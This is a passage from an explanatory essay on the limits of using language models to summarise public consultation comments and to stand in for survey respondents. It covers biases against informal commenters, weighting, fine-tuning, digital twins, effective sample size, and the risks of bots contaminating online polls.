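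The content of informal comments may disadvantage them more than their length does. Law firms concentrate on legal points and companies on costs, which are the subjects agencies are most clearly obliged to address. Individuals raise a much wider range of concerns, and fewer than one in ten of their comments are technical, compared with 30% of all comments. A tool that looks for claims about specific provisions would find many in a law firm's submission and perhaps none in the restaurant worker's comment. This bias would come from the consultation's rules as much as from the model, and a human official might pass over the same comment.

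Models' summaries can also miss rare opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this with 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions. The researchers asked participants whether they considered their view a minority one, then scored how well models' summaries represented each group. They attribute a gap between the groups on the tariff question to the small number of minority responses, which the models were therefore more likely to overlook. According to the abstract, the order of responses can also bias a summary, and language models' ratings of summaries agree only weakly with people's. An agency that uses one model to check another's summary may therefore miss omissions that its own staff would notice.

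### Remedies

One easy improvement is to change how the model answers. Chen and colleagues got much better overall results by asking the model for probabilities. Suchecki and Florès describe another method, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, in which the model answers in its own words and software converts the text into a rating. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, this method ranked people's intention to buy with about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. But decisions about buying personal-care products may be simpler than decisions about trusting AI, and neither method restores the differences between individuals.

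Weighting doesn't help much either. Pollsters weight a sample so that each group counts in proportion to its size:

estimate = Σ (group's share of the population × estimate for the group)

Weighting synthetic answers to match the population can correct for a sample with too many graduates, but not for wrong answers within a group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of adults have degrees, and that 45% of graduates and 57% of other adults are worried about AI. Then about 52% of all adults are worried. If the model gives 45% for both groups, the weighted estimate is 45% whatever the mix of personas. When Chen and colleagues weighted their synthetic answers this way, the gap between those answers and the real results hardly changed.

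Developers can also train a model on survey answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites research in which training on international surveys brought models' answers closer to the real distributions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that training similarly improved models' estimates of the share of people who choose each answer, but the trained models still failed to reproduce which opinions people tend to hold together. A model trained this way might correctly predict how many people are worried about AI and how many use it at work, yet misjudge how many of the worried people use it at work.

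More detail about real people also helps. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a study that built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts and reported a relative accuracy of 85%. That figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the twins would be right 68% of the time. But a researcher who has interviewed 1,000 people has already done most of the work that synthetic respondents are supposed to save. Other twins have done worse. Suchecki and Florès cite 19 studies in which the average correlation between twins and the people they were modelled on was only about 0.2.

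A pollster could instead interview a smaller number of people and use synthetic answers to make the results more precise. The standard method compares each person's real answer with their twin's, then uses the average difference to correct a much larger synthetic sample. If the correlation between real and synthetic answers is ρ, then n interviews become worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

At the correlation of 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini, 1,000 interviews would be worth about 1,085, so at present synthetic respondents can safely replace very few real ones. For the 1,000 interviews to be worth 2,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.71.

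Surveying people has problems too. Peng and Yang note that response rates have fallen for years and that bots increasingly contaminate online surveys. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each answering 200 surveys a day for a dollar apiece, could make $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. Pew chooses its own panel members and surveys each of them less than twice a month on average, so the same scheme would earn about $22. Pew has tested synthetic respondents but doesn't use them in its reporting, because it considers asking real people a core part of polling. The American Association for Public Opinion Research is more permissive. Its *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026) recommends testing, human oversight and disclosure for any use of AI in surveys.

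Surveys of real people could also capture some of what percentages leave out. Pollsters can ask people to explain in their own words why AI worries or excites them, have a model sort the answers by theme, and publish the full answers beside the totals. The model would then be summarising what restaurant workers, for example, wrote instead of simulating their views, and readers could check the summary against the answers.
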